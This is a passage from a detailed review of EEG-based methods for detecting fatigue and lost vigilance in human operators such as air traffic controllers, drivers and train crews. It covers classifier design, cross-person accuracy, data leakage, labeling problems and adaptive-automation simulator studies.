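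Suppose theta averages 10 units in alert segments and 12 in fatigued ones, with a standard deviation of 2. Alpha averages 10 and 14, with a standard deviation of 4. The weight for theta is (12 − 10)/2² = 0.5 and the weight for alpha is (14 − 10)/4² = 0.25. The halfway point is theta 11 and alpha 12, so b is −(0.5 × 11 + 0.25 × 12) = −8.5:

y = 0.5 × theta + 0.25 × alpha − 8.5

A segment with theta at 13 and alpha at 11 scores 0.75, so the classifier labels it fatigued. A segment with theta at 10 and alpha at 13 scores −0.25, so it is labeled alert even though alpha is above its halfway point. If the readings follow bell curves, a classifier using either feature alone would mislabel about 31 percent of segments, and one using both would mislabel about 24 percent.

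Scores for single segments fluctuate, as single readings of band power do, so practical systems average them, which adds some delay. Neighboring segments share many of the same fluctuations, so averaging reduces the noise less than it would if the errors were independent.

The last step is to set the threshold for an alarm. In the invented example, raising it from 0 to 0.5 would cut false alarms from 24 to 14 percent of alert segments but increase misses from 24 to 36 percent of fatigued ones. The right setting depends partly on how many false alarms an operator will put up with in a shift. Di Flumeri and colleagues used a similar linear classifier to control adaptive automation for air traffic controllers.

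### Why accuracy falls on new people

*EEG-based Evaluation of Mental Fatigue Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, a study by Liu, Lan and colleagues from Nanyang Technological University and Fraunhofer Singapore, shows how large the drop can be. The researchers wanted to monitor workers such as crane operators. Seven young men listened to relaxing music for half an hour, then did three half-hour memory tasks of increasing difficulty. They watched a sequence of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one or two steps earlier. In the hardest version they also had to keep track of spoken letters.

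Liu and colleagues treated the four periods as four levels of fatigue. When they trained and tested on the same man, their best classifier identified the level correctly in 93.45 percent of four-second segments. When they trained on six men and tested on the seventh, the best result was 39.80 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The linear support vector machine that did best in the same-person test scored only 28 percent on new people with the same features, so same-person accuracy did not predict which method would work on someone new.

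The invented classifier shows one reason for the drop. A colleague with naturally strong alpha might average 18 units when alert instead of 10. With theta at 10, this colleague scores +1.0 when fully alert, so the classifier wrongly classifies them as fatigued. If theta then rises by 2 and alpha by 4, as before, the score goes up to +3.0. The score rises with fatigue as it should but is too high throughout, and lowering b by 2 would fix it. Changing b would not help with someone whose alpha falls as they tire, because the weight for alpha would have the wrong sign.

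*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, in which both the person and the task were new. The researchers trained their programs on two vigilance tasks. In one, people watched a simplified air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, and in the other they judged the lengths of parallel lines. In the test task, 14 people picked out large circles among small circles and squares, and the researchers held out two of them at a time.

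The best program tested, a neural network that used band power, reached a balanced accuracy of 64 percent (95% confidence interval 59 to 69), where guessing would give 50 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on alert segments and the accuracy on fatigued ones, so a program cannot score well by always naming the more common state. A second network, which used raw voltages, reached 56 percent (51 to 61). A third, which first compressed the raw voltages into a shorter description, did no better than chance.

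Individual results varied widely around the average. The band-power network beat chance in nine of the 14 people. It scored above 80 percent in two people but only 46 percent in another. That person had the highest score of anyone with the raw-voltage network, so a bad recording is unlikely to explain the low score.

The 64 percent accuracy is probably slightly too high, because Kamrud and colleagues tried many settings for each network and picked the best result using the same people on whom they measured accuracy. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), a methods guide, recommends choosing settings on separate data. The result still suggests that some EEG change linked to long watches carries over to new people and new tasks. However, the detector is not reliable enough for an alarm, since for five of the 14 people it was not demonstrably better than a coin toss.

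### What deep networks and pretrained models change

A deep network can learn patterns directly from the voltages, including ones that nobody thought to calculate, such as the shape of a wave or the order of events. But it must also learn the information that band power provides directly, and most fatigue datasets contain at most a few dozen people. This may be why Kamrud's raw-voltage networks did worse.

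More recent designs have improved on this only modestly. *LBSNet* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks on two driving datasets, keeping all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The labels in SADT come from the reaction times of 11 people. The labels in SEED-VIG come from the proportion of time that people's eyes were closed during simulated driving, as measured by eye-tracking glasses.

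Their own network, LBSNet, was the most accurate on both, about six percentage points ahead of EEGNet, the weakest of the eight. LBSNet has about 1,300 parameters, compared with roughly 76,000 in its closest competitor, so making a network bigger does not seem to be enough to make it more accurate.

Pretraining is meant to compensate for the shortage of labeled data. A model first learns the general structure of EEG from large collections of unlabeled recordings, and researchers then adapt it to a particular task. In *NeurDuo-EEG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 3,955 hours of EEG from 17 public datasets. They cut the signal from each electrode into half-second pieces and replaced each piece with one of 2,048 codes that describe its mix of frequencies. The model learned to predict the next code at every electrode, which requires no labels because the next code is already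 in the recording.

Wang and colleagues adapted the model by fine-tuning it, adjusting all its values using labeled examples. Freezing the model and training only a simple classifier on its output takes less computation. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method for its main comparison of ten pretrained models on dozens of tasks. Both papers include SEED-VIG, as does *CSBrain* (2025), which introduced another pretrained model.

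In some of these tests, the model predicted eye closure as a number rather than a category. The results are reported as R², the share of the variation in eye closure that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Source | Models | Data and label | Result on new people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
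| Jia and colleagues | Eight networks without pretraining | SADT, two states from reaction time | 67.4–73.7% | 50% |
| Jia and colleagues | The same eight | SEED-VIG, two states from eye closure | 56.9–62.7% | Not stated |
| Lu and colleagues | Ten pretrained, frozen | SEED-VIG, three levels | 33.3–44.0% | 33.3% |
| *CSBrain* | Four pretrained | SEED-VIG, degree of eye closure | R² 0.07–0.24 | R² 0 |
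| Wang and colleagues | Pretrained, fine-tuned | SEED-VIG, degree of eye closure | R² 0.18–0.36 | R² 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three classical methods | SEED-VIG, degree of eye closure | R² −0.02–0.11 | R² 0 |

Pretraining helps, but the best model still leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in eye closure unexplained. The largest version of NeurDuo-EEG, with 68 million parameters, did worse than the version with 24 million (R² of 0.29 against 0.36). One classical method's predictions correlated fairly well with eye closure (r = 0.445) but had an R² of only 0.03. They tended to rise and fall with the real values but had the wrong level or scale, much like the invented classifier's predictions for the colleague with strong alpha waves.

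The frozen models barely beat guessing on SEED-VIG. When Lu and colleagues used them to sort sleep recordings into five stages, the best reached 69 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The models evidently contain useful information about sleep, but information about degrees of wakefulness is harder to extract.

Small differences between the papers' results mean little. On the same dataset, the pretrained model CBraMod has an R² of 0.07 in *CSBrain* and 0.20 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The *CSBrain* test set contained only four people, so one unusual driver could change the result a lot.

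Lu and colleagues count 21 people in SEED-VIG and Jia and colleagues count 23, for the same 20,355 segments. That total is exactly 23 times 885, which suggests 23 recordings of equal length, perhaps with two people recorded twice. If so, a researcher who treated each recording as a different person could put the same driver in both the training and test data.

The eye-tracker label also limits what SEED-VIG can show. A perfect score would mean that EEG could reproduce the eye tracker's reading, which a camera can provide without electrodes. A supervisor who stared at the screen without taking anything in would be labeled alert because their eyes were open.

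### Test data that resemble the training data

EEG segments recorded a few seconds apart look alike for reasons unrelated to fatigue. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* explains that they share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the brain's background state. If researchers shuffle the segments before dividing them into training and test sets, information leaks from one set to the other.

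If a one-hour recording yields 900 four-second segments and a random fifth of them go into the test set, about 96 percent of the test segments will have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A program could then label most of them correctly by copying the label of the most similar training segment, without learning anything about fatigue that would apply on another day.

The Singapore results may reflect leakage. Nearest-neighbor classification, one of the methods Liu and colleagues tried, does this kind of copying. Using only the energy of the signal, it was 84 percent accurate on people whose data it had trained on, while four other methods scored between 31 and 59 percent with the same feature. Its accuracy fell to 28 percent on new people. Leakage would produce these results, but nearest-neighbor classification can also pick up irregular patterns that simpler methods miss.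 Liu and colleagues divided each man's data into fifths but do not say whether they shuffled the segments first.

Mixing several people's data creates another shortcut, because EEG is distinctive enough to identify individuals. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) warns that a program meant to detect a disease can instead memorize which people have it. A fatigue classifier could likewise memorize participants if some contributed mostly fatigued segments and others mostly alert ones.

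High scores are still being published from tests in which the same person's data may appear in both the training and test sets. *Non-Markovian Dynamical Systems Modeling of Electroencephalogram-based Brain Activity* (Saghi, Riabukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.33 percent accuracy on three levels of fatigue, defined by how often people pressed a button to say that they felt tired. The paper describes dividing the dataset at random rather than by person. Its detailed scores are also consistent with a test set of only 30 examples, 28 of them classified correctly. If the test set was that small, the uncertainty from sampling alone would run from about 79 to 98 percent.

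How much leakage inflates a score depends on the task. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared more than 100,000 trained models and recommends dividing data by person unless the intended use allows training on the same individual. Lu and colleagues tested some of their models with and without dividing the data by person, though not on fatigue. On the task of identifying which of two voices a listener was attending to, CBraMod scored 80 percent on new segments from people in its training data and 38 percent on new people, where guessing gives 50 percent. On the task of sorting recordings into nine emotions, it scored 48 percent either way. Because the difference ranges from zero to more than 40 points, readers cannot apply a standard correction to a published fatigue score.

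Researchers need to test a classifier meant for new operators on people who were not in the training data. If it is meant for a single operator, they need to test it on a separate block of the recording or, better, on a recording from a different day. They also have to choose features and electrodes using only the training data, because *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* counts choosing them before the data are split as another form of leakage.

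### Labels that follow the clock

Dividing the data by person does not help if the labels are wrong. Many studies label the start of a session alert and the end fatigued. Over the same period, electrode gel dries, the cap shifts and people slump in their seats. A classifier can learn to detect any of these changes instead of fatigue. Because they happen to most people, it may still predict the labels correctly for someone new.

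In the Singapore experiment, the labels also followed the task. Liu and colleagues based them on a fatigue questionnaire, but all seven men's scores rose from each period to the next, so the four fatigue levels matched relaxing music, two letter tasks and a combined letter and sound task, always in that order. A program that could tell listening to music from remembering letters would have scored well even if nobody had become tired.

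Kamrud and colleagues chose their labels more carefully. They divided each task into quarters and measured performance with a score that rewards both speed and accuracy. Their fitted trend lines showed everyone performing best at the start of each task. They then labeled the first quarter attentive and the last quarter impaired, and left out the middle two. The performance data support these labels, but the labels are still based on time on task. The test task also came last in a two-hour session, so people had already done two other tasks before its "attentive" quarter began.

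The discarded quarters could have helped show whether the classifier tracked performance or a steady drift, such as drying gel. Some people performed worst in the second or third quarter instead of the last. Their fatigue scores should have peaked in that quarter if the classifier tracked performance, but kept rising to the end if it tracked drift.

Most experiments could easily add a rest break as another check on whether a classifier detects fatigue. Rest relieves mental fatigue but does not rewet dried electrode gel. If the classifier's score stayed high when people came back rested and performing well, it would probably be responding to changes in the equipment or to elapsed time. A lower score after the break would be encouraging, though it could also reflect relief from boredom or sleepiness.

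Labels based on reaction time avoid the clock, but supervisors seldom have to react to anything. Eye closure mainly reflects sleepiness.

### Are labels from EEG circular?

Giorgi and colleagues proposed taking the fatigue label from the EEG itself. They recruited 28 professional drivers but analyzed only 14, after excluding ten for motion sickness in the simulator and four for corrupted data. The men did 15 minutes of demanding driving, then spent 45 minutes on an easy, monotonous route. They did this first in a simulator and again five or six months later in a real vehicle, on a matching route without traffic. To keep the driving comparable, the researchers analyzed only the longest straight stretch of each lap.

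They compared two ways of choosing a low-fatigue and a high-fatigue period. The first used elapsed time, comparing the first two passes along the straight with the last two. The second used an EEG drowsiness index:

index = alpha while driving / highest alpha during one minute of rest with eyes closed

Alpha is strong when people relax with their eyes closed, so the researchers treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of drowsiness. They labeled the periods when each driver's index was lowest as low fatigue and the periods when it was highest as high fatigue.

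When the periods were labelled by elapsed time, none of the seven eye and heart measures differed between the two periods. The abstract reports no significant difference between them, but the EEG index rose from the start of the drive to the end (p = 0.008 in the results section, 0.025 in the discussion). When the periods were labelled by EEG, heart rate was higher in the high-fatigue periods (p = 0.031). Blink length and size seemed to change in opposite directions in the simulator and on the road, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

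The EEG part of this comparison is circular, as Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge. If you choose the periods with the highest and lowest index, the index will differ between them even if the driver's state never changed. In twenty random readings from a bell curve, the highest and lowest differ by about 3.7 standard deviations on average. The method will therefore find a "high fatigue" period in every drive, including one in which the driver stayed fresh.

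The heart-rate result came from a separate wrist sensor, so it avoids this circularity and suggests that something in the body changed along with alpha. But heart rate was one of seven measures, and seven independent tests would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05 even if nothing had changed. The researchers interpret the faster heartbeat as extra effort to fight off fatigue, which is possible, but they had no measure of driving performance to confirm it. The blink measures came from the same EEG headset as the index, so they are not fully independent of it. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement lists four authors as employees of BrainSigns, a company in Rome.

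Drivers reported more sleepiness after the monotonous route, with the median rising from 2 to 4 on a nine-point scale. This suggests that the drive made them somewhat less alert. However, they gave ratings only before and after the drive, so the ratings cannot show whether drivers were most fatigued during the high-index periods.

Training an EEG classifier on labels from an EEG index is circular, because the classifier would only learn to reproduce the index. The same labels could teach a classifier to detect fatigue from a heart monitor or eye camera, provided that the index is valid. To validate it, researchers would have to show that it predicts missed signals better than elapsed time alone, as with any other measure of alpha.

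### Calibration and its cost

Researchers usually handle differences between people by calibrating the system for each operator. The easiest way is to record a short baseline at rest. Giorgi and colleagues recorded each driver for a minute with his eyes closed. They used this recording to scale his alpha against its resting level and to find the frequency at which it was strongest, so that they could measure a narrow band centered on that frequency instead of using the same band for everyone.

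A resting baseline corrects for naturally strong alpha but cannot show how a person's EEG changes with fatigue. Measuring that change requires tiring the person out and recording them while fatigued. Liu and colleagues needed about two hours per person for this and concluded that it was impractical in real use. At a control center with 100 operators, their full session of two and a half hours would take 250 hours of staff time, not counting repeat sessions.

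Calibration may well have to be repeated, because electrode contact and the background EEG change from one session to the next. A long calibration session also has the labeling problem described earlier. If the system learns from one recording with the alert part at the start and the fatigued part at the end, it may learn how the electrode signal changed during that session instead of how fatigue changes the EEG. The 93.45 percent result from Singapore doesn't rule this out, because each man's training and test segments came from the same session.

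Short baselines also have a weakness in shift work, because they depend on the operator being rested when the recording begins. If a controller arrives tired for a night shift, the system may treat that state as normal and measure any further fatigue against it.

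## Simulator studies with controllers, pilots and drivers

Detecting a supervisor's fatigue helps only if it leads to a useful response. In a simulator, researchers can connect the EEG to the automation and test whether people then work better, without putting aircraft at risk. NASA researchers tried this in the 1990s with a simple joystick task, and a European project later tested a similar system on professional air traffic controllers.

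### The engagement index

The NASA system used the engagement index described earlier, beta / (alpha + theta), which should rise when people are alert and involved. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) used the index to switch the automation of a tracking task on and off (*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*). The person either used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target (manual mode) or watched the computer do it (automatic mode).

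When the index fell, the system gave the tracking task to the person, and when the index rose, the computer took over again. This is negative feedback, because each switch counteracts the change that triggered it. The researchers also tested positive feedback, in which the computer took over the tracking when the index fell, leaving the person with less to do.

Running the system with both negative and positive feedback helped the researchers choose between formulas. If a formula reflects engagement, and manual tracking raises engagement, then negative feedback should make the system alternate quickly between modes, while positive feedback should keep it in one mode for long, irregular spells. A formula unrelated to engagement should produce similar switching under both. The engagement index showed the clearest contrast of the candidates, which included beta divided by alpha, and researchers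 still use it. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded EEG from 29 people during flight-like tasks at three levels of difficulty and a vigilance condition.

This method of selection shows that the index responds when a person starts or stops tracking by hand, but not that it falls as people tire or that people with a higher index make fewer mistakes. Pope and colleagues also tested only six people, and reported how often the system switched but not how well anyone tracked.

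Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students and measured their tracking. Each student completed three 16-minute trials with one of three formulas, and the feedback alternated between negative and positive every four minutes. Only the engagement index consistently produced more switches under negative feedback. Among the 18 students with usable tracking data, the average error was 11.07 under negative feedback, about 8 percent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback.

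That is weak support for the engagement index in particular, because the benefit did not differ reliably between the three formulas. But with six students per formula, a real difference would have been hard to detect. The comparison also cannot show whether negative feedback helped the students or positive feedback hindered them, since positive feedback takes work away from people just as they disengage.

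These early systems responded to whether the index was rising or falling and ignored its level. Suppose a person's index averages 0.40 when they are rested and has fallen to 0.20. If the next reading is 0.22, the system automates the task because the index is rising, even though it is only about half the person's usual level. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) used a later version that compared each reading with the person's own baseline.

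### Does the timing matter?

Switching between manual and automatic control may help people regardless of what triggers it. Prinzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which six pilots tracked better when the mode changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 30 or 60. A timer could trigger such changes without EEG, so to show that EEG adds a benefit, researchers have to compare EEG-driven switching with the same amount of switching at times unrelated to the person's state.

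Prinzel and colleagues tested 36 people in three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG triggered switches in the tracking task. Each person in the second group was "yoked" to someone in the first and received the same sequence of switches, regardless of their own EEG. The third group received random sequences. The first group made smaller tracking errors and rated their workload lower than the other two groups. They also had larger event-related potentials to tones they were listening for, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

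This result is the strongest evidence from the NASA work that EEG is useful for timing changes in automation. The researchers measured the benefit with a joystick and a questionnaire rather than with the index that controlled the system. The comparison with the yoked group also rules out the number of switches as the explanation.

However, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did not find the same benefit in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In three 15-minute trials, students tracked a target, managed fuel tanks and watched gauges, all at the same time. Automation usually corrected gauges that went out of range, but occasionally it failed and the students had to notice. For 18 students, the tracking task changed in response to their own EEG. Another 18 were yoked to them and received the same changes regardless of their own EEG.

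The groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload. The students with EEG-driven automation caught 87 percent of the failures, compared with 77 percent for the yoked students. This is the result closest to a supervisor's job, but an experiment of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true benefit that large. The one favorable finding concerned students who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation. When yoked, they remembered less of what the displays showed than other students did, but not when their own EEG controlled the switching.

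In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students automate the tracking for ten seconds at a time by pressing a key. These students managed the fuel worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload at 73, compared with their partners' 61. Deciding when to ask for help evidently adds to workload, which is an argument for having a system decide, if it can do so accurately.

All of these experiments used short trials with plenty to do, so they are weak evidence about a controller who watches a quiet screen for most of an afternoon. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, reviewed research on interfaces that adapt to the operator's mental state and found surprisingly little on long, continuous use.

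### An adaptive system for air traffic controllers

The experiment by Di Flumeri and colleagues was much closer to real supervision. Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service, all men and 45 years old on average, monitored simulated traffic based on real data from Munich Airport. Each 45-minute scenario included about 100 aircraft. Each controller did two scenarios in random order, one with automation fixed at the highest level and one in which the level changed based on his EEG.

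At the high level, the system accepted incoming aircraft and resolved conflicts itself. At the low level, the controller had to do both, while also handling a larger sector and answering questions about the traffic. If an eye tracker found that he had not looked at an aircraft while it flew 1.5 nautical miles (about 22 seconds at 250 knots), the display highlighted it.

Before these scenarios, each controller did a 15-minute calibration scenario at the high level. The researchers asked him questions about the traffic at the third and fifth minutes to keep him alert early on, then left him to watch. They labeled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low, and trained a linear discriminant classifier, like the one described earlier, on these recordings. The classifier used theta and beta at the front of the head and alpha and theta further back. The researchers set the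 boundaries of each band according to the controller's own alpha peak.

The classifier produced a vigilance score meant to be near 1 when the controller was vigilant and near 0 when he was not. The system averaged this score over 30 seconds. Every five minutes, it lowered the level of automation if the score had mostly been low and raised it if the score had mostly been high. This rule avoids constant switching but is slow. If a controller lost focus just after the middle of one five-minute period, he would still count as mostly vigilant at the next check, so the system could take about seven and a half minutes to respond.

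| Measure | Fixed high automation | EEG-driven automation | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | p = 0.0023 |
| Share of time rated low-vigilance | 60% | 39% | p = 0.002 |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Time before first look at a new aircraft | About 4–5 seconds | About 4 seconds | p = 0.045 |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | p = 0.034 |
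| Overall workload rating | 38 | 43 | Not significant |
| Performance | Not measured | Not measured | None |

According to the vigilance score, adaptation reduced the average controller's time in low vigilance by more than nine minutes in a 45-minute scenario. Eye tracking showed that controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner, which seems to support this result. But at the low level of automation, they had to accept new aircraft by hand, and the display highlighted any they had neglected. Both features would make people look sooner even if their alertness had not changed.

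Di Flumeri and colleagues chose fixations per second as a sign of general activity and therefore of vigilance, which would make the lower rate under EEG-driven automation a bad sign. In their discussion, they interpret it as a good sign, because fewer and longer fixations can mean that people are taking in more of what they see. Either interpretation is reasonable, but the measure cannot be used to test the system if both more and fewer fixations can count as higher vigilance.

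Controllers reported slightly fewer stray thoughts, less frustration and more workload with the adaptive system, but none of the questionnaire differences was statistically significant. The system was supposed to increase workload by giving bored controllers something to do.

The abstract also mentions support from performance measures, but according to the discussion, the researchers could not measure performance because controllers have nothing to do when the automation is in full control. The experiment therefore does not show whether the adaptive system helped anyone notice a conflict.

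### What the vigilance score tracked

The experiment's main outcome was the same score that controlled the automation. The system changed the controller's work when the score was low, and the researchers then found that the score was higher. This shows that the feedback loop worked. Whether the controllers became more vigilant depends on whether the score measures vigilance, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

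One problem is the calibration, which labeled controllers as having low vigilance only because they were in the last five minutes of a 15-minute period. This label has the same weakness as others based on elapsed time. The classifier may also have learned to distinguish controllers who expected a question from those who didn't. *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2014), a study of armed drone operators, instead labeled EEG from difficult tasks as normal vigilance and EEG from easy tasks as low vigilance. A classifier trained that way may detect only the operator's workload. If it controlled adaptive automation, its vigilance score would rise whenever the system gave the operator more work, however tired the operator was.

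The other reason is that manual work changes the EEG directly. Controllers used a mouse much more at the low level of automation. Moving a hand, or even preparing to, typically reduces alpha over the parts of the cortex that control movement, and this reduction would tend to shift the score toward greater vigilance. Two of the electrodes, CP3 and CP4, are close to those areas.

In a companion paper, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, some of the same researchers (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed recordings from ten of the controllers without the central electrodes, including CP3 and CP4, because hand movements affect them. But they did this after the experiment. The score that had controlled the automation, which improved from 0.42 to 0.51, came from a system that included those electrodes.

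Sebastiani and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which thirteen students did the psychomotor vigilance task described earlier in two ten-minute sessions, with a visual search task in between. The students were slowest in the ninth minute of each session, so the researchers labeled the first minute high vigilance and the ninth minute low. These labels are better than those for the controllers because the students' reactions had measurably slowed.

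Alpha at the back of the head rose between the first and ninth minutes, as did beta and gamma at the front. The increase in beta fits poorly with the engagement index, which treats higher beta as greater engagement. The NASA researchers measured beta further back on the head, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, a system designed on the assumption that beta always falls with vigilance would have misjudged the vigilance of these students. Muscle tension in the forehead could also explain some of the increase.

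In the students, the correlation between the vigilance score and reaction time was −0.24 (p = 0.008). This correlation compares each person's faster and slower minutes, so lasting differences between people do not affect it. People reacted more slowly when their score was lower, as expected of a vigilance measure, but the score accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in reaction time. Some of that may simply reflect the passage of time, because reactions slowed and the score fell over the same ten minutes.

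Sebastiani and colleagues report up to 84 percent accuracy in distinguishing high from low vigilance in the controllers. This figure uses the threshold that worked best on the test recordings, whereas a working system would need a threshold chosen in advance. They trained the classifier separately on each controller's calibration recording, so this was not a cross-subject test, but they did carry over the choice of electrode positions from the students.

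Reducing the electrodes to two lowered the results by 4 to 17 percent in the controllers. None of the differences between sets of electrodes was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a loss large enough to matter. Two electrodes would be far more comfortable over a shift, but Sebastiani and colleagues warn that a system with so few may be more likely to confuse fatigue with other mental states, such as workload.

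The score also fell significantly over time in both scenarios, including the one with adaptive automation. Di Flumeri and colleagues had found the same pattern and concluded that adaptation slows the loss of vigilance without stopping it. This is plausible, but the score would also fall in both scenarios, and fall less in the one with more manual work, if the electrodes drifted steadily and the score rose temporarily whenever the controller used the mouse.

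The existing recordings could help separate these explanations. Each controller answered questionnaires between the two scenarios, and that pause could serve as the rest-break check suggested earlier.

Comparing manual and automatic periods within the adaptive scenario would not help, because the system uses the EEG to choose which periods are manual. Freeman's students did the same task under two switching rules, which produced opposite results. Under positive feedback, they had less alpha during manual tracking than during automatic tracking, but under negative feedback they had more.

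### Which results hold up

The time controllers took to look at a new aircraft was measured independently of the EEG score, so it can be used to check the score. The fairest comparison is within the fixed scenario, where the display and the controllers' duties never changed. If the score measured vigilance, controllers should have looked at new aircraft sooner when it was high. They took about 4 seconds when the score was high and about 5 when it was low, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant only in the adaptive scenario, where the display sometimes directed their attention. Di Flumeri and colleagues say there was no significant difference in the fixed scenario because nothing in it changed. But the controllers' vigilance was supposed to be changing, and the score should have detected that.

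The experiment also had no group with randomly timed switches, as Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge. They expect random switching would also help, but less. Prinzel's experiment supports this and Bailey's does not, but neither tested professionals on a long watch. A timer that gave controllers some manual work every ten minutes might therefore have done just as well.

The controller study therefore provides good evidence that an EEG system can run live for 45 minutes and change an interface without a person operating it. It provides some evidence that people monitoring a highly automated system become less engaged, since the decline in the score agrees with decades of vigilance research. It provides only weak evidence that the EEG score triggered interventions at the right moments. Four of the ten authors worked for BrainSigns, and the team had patented its classifier. These ties don't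 justify rejecting the results, but they make replication by an independent team more important.

### Does EEG change before the eyes do?

Wearing electrodes may be worthwhile if EEG reveals fatigue earlier than an eye camera does. In *Neurophysiological mental fatigue assessment for developing user-centered Artificial Intelligence*, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does with 26 male professional drivers in a simulator. As in the team's later study, described above, the men did 15 minutes of demanding driving and then 45 minutes on an easy, repetitive route. The researchers wanted to help people who supervise self-driving cars, but these drivers did all the steering themselves.

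Giorgi and colleagues divided the easy drive into three 15-minute parts. An EEG drowsiness index, based on alpha activity at the back of the head, was higher in the second part than in the first (p = 0.003) and stayed high. The drivers did not blink more often until the third part. Heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin conductance did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that fatigue appeared first in brain activity and then in eye activity.

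Their results weaken this conclusion. The drivers' blinks were already shorter in the second part (p = 0.03), so one eye measure changed as early as the EEG did. Shorter blinks are also an odd sign of fatigue, because sleepy people tend to blink more slowly. The 15-minute averages cannot show whether the EEG changed one minute or twenty minutes before the blink rate.

The drivers felt sleepier and more fatigued after the easy route. The only measure of their performance was how quickly they pressed a button on the steering wheel when a false engine alarm went off, which happened nine times during the drive. Yet on average they responded faster in the last part than in the first (p < 0.001), so an alarm based on the EEG index would have warned of fatigue while their reactions were improving.

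Giorgi and colleagues suggest that practice made all the drivers faster and that fatigue canceled the benefit in some of them, though they describe this explanation as speculative. After seeing the results, they split the drivers into 12 whose reactions had slowed, whom they called fatigued, and 14 whose reactions had sped up. The EEG index rose in both groups, but the rise was significant by the second part in the group that slowed and only by the third part in the group that sped up, which fits their explanation.

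However, each of the three parts had only about three of the nine alarms, so a single slow response could put a driver in the fatigued group. The researchers also did not test directly whether the EEG changed differently in the two groups, though they did find such a difference in blink rate (p = 0.01). Blink rate is therefore the only physiological measure in the experiment shown to follow the difference in the drivers' reactions. A car manufacturer could reasonably take these results as support for using a camera to monitor drivers' blinks.

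The researchers measured blinks from an EEG electrode on the forehead, so the comparison was also not quite between electrodes and a camera. They discarded 21 percent of the EEG and blink data on average because of artefacts. A camera would lose different data, for example in poor light or when the driver looked away.

### What simulators cannot show

A simulator's great advantage is that researchers can stage an emergency safely, but Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure whether controllers would have caught one, partly because they had too few scenarios. If controllers miss 10 percent of conflicts when alert and 20 percent when fatigued, as in the earlier example, and each scenario contains one conflict, researchers would need about 200 scenarios in each condition, rather than the 14 that Di Flumeri and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

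Adding conflicts would reduce the number of scenarios needed, but people watch more carefully when they expect frequent problems. In Bailey's second experiment, students caught 91 percent of automation failures when it failed 35 percent of the time, but only 80 percent when it failed 10 percent of the time. Real automation fails far less often than that. A simulator with enough emergencies to measure performance may therefore keep operators more alert than the real job would.

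Most simulator sessions are also short. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional train crews drove a simulated train for two eight-hour shifts. Moderately fatigued drivers made more errors of commission, such as braking unnecessarily. Extremely fatigued drivers stopped making these errors but much more often failed to act. A 45-minute session may produce only mild fatigue, and a marker that tracks mild fatigue may not track the extreme fatigue in which people fail to respond.

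The simulator conditions also made it easier to record clean EEG. The controllers sat in a comfortable armchair, wore gel electrodes, gave commands with a mouse and were told to keep their heads still. Sebastiani and colleagues still had to discard 18.5 percent of the recording segments. Controllers at work turn to other screens and talk to pilots and colleagues, which adds muscle artefacts.

A single session also cannot show how people adjust to such a system over months. Freeman noted that even hours or days of practice might change the results. Controllers could come to rely on the system to keep them alert, or learn which behavior makes it hand over more work. Handing a task to the wrong person at the wrong moment has no real consequences in a simulator, but a controller with real aircraft would have to deal with them. The most direct way to find out how well simulator results carry over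 to real work is to record the same kind of operator in both settings, as Bosch and colleagues have done with train drivers.

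## Evidence from trains, mines and other workplaces

Bosch and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers in a train simulator in the summer of 2024, and six others on a real line in Saxony the following March. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a memory task and then drove for another 15 minutes. During both drives, they had to sound the horn whenever they spotted an orange target beside the track. In the memory task, they listened to a series of three-digit numbers and typed either the latest one or one from up to three steps earlier. On the real line, they did the memory task with the train stopped, and no other trains used the track during the experiment.

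The researchers expected theta, alpha and beta power to be higher in the second drive. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023) had seen much of this pattern in *Assessing the development of mental fatigue during simulated flights*, where 31 people did a 90-minute flight task. Alpha power rose early and then leveled off, while theta power rose slowly throughout.

| Measure | Predicted change | Simulator, first and second drive | Real line, first and second drive |
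|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1–9) | Up | 3.21, 5.50 | 2.17, 3.33 |
| Theta at the front of the head | Up | 5.87, 5.81 | 6.77, 5.37 |
| Alpha further back | Up | 5.06, 4.97 | 2.49, 2.36 |
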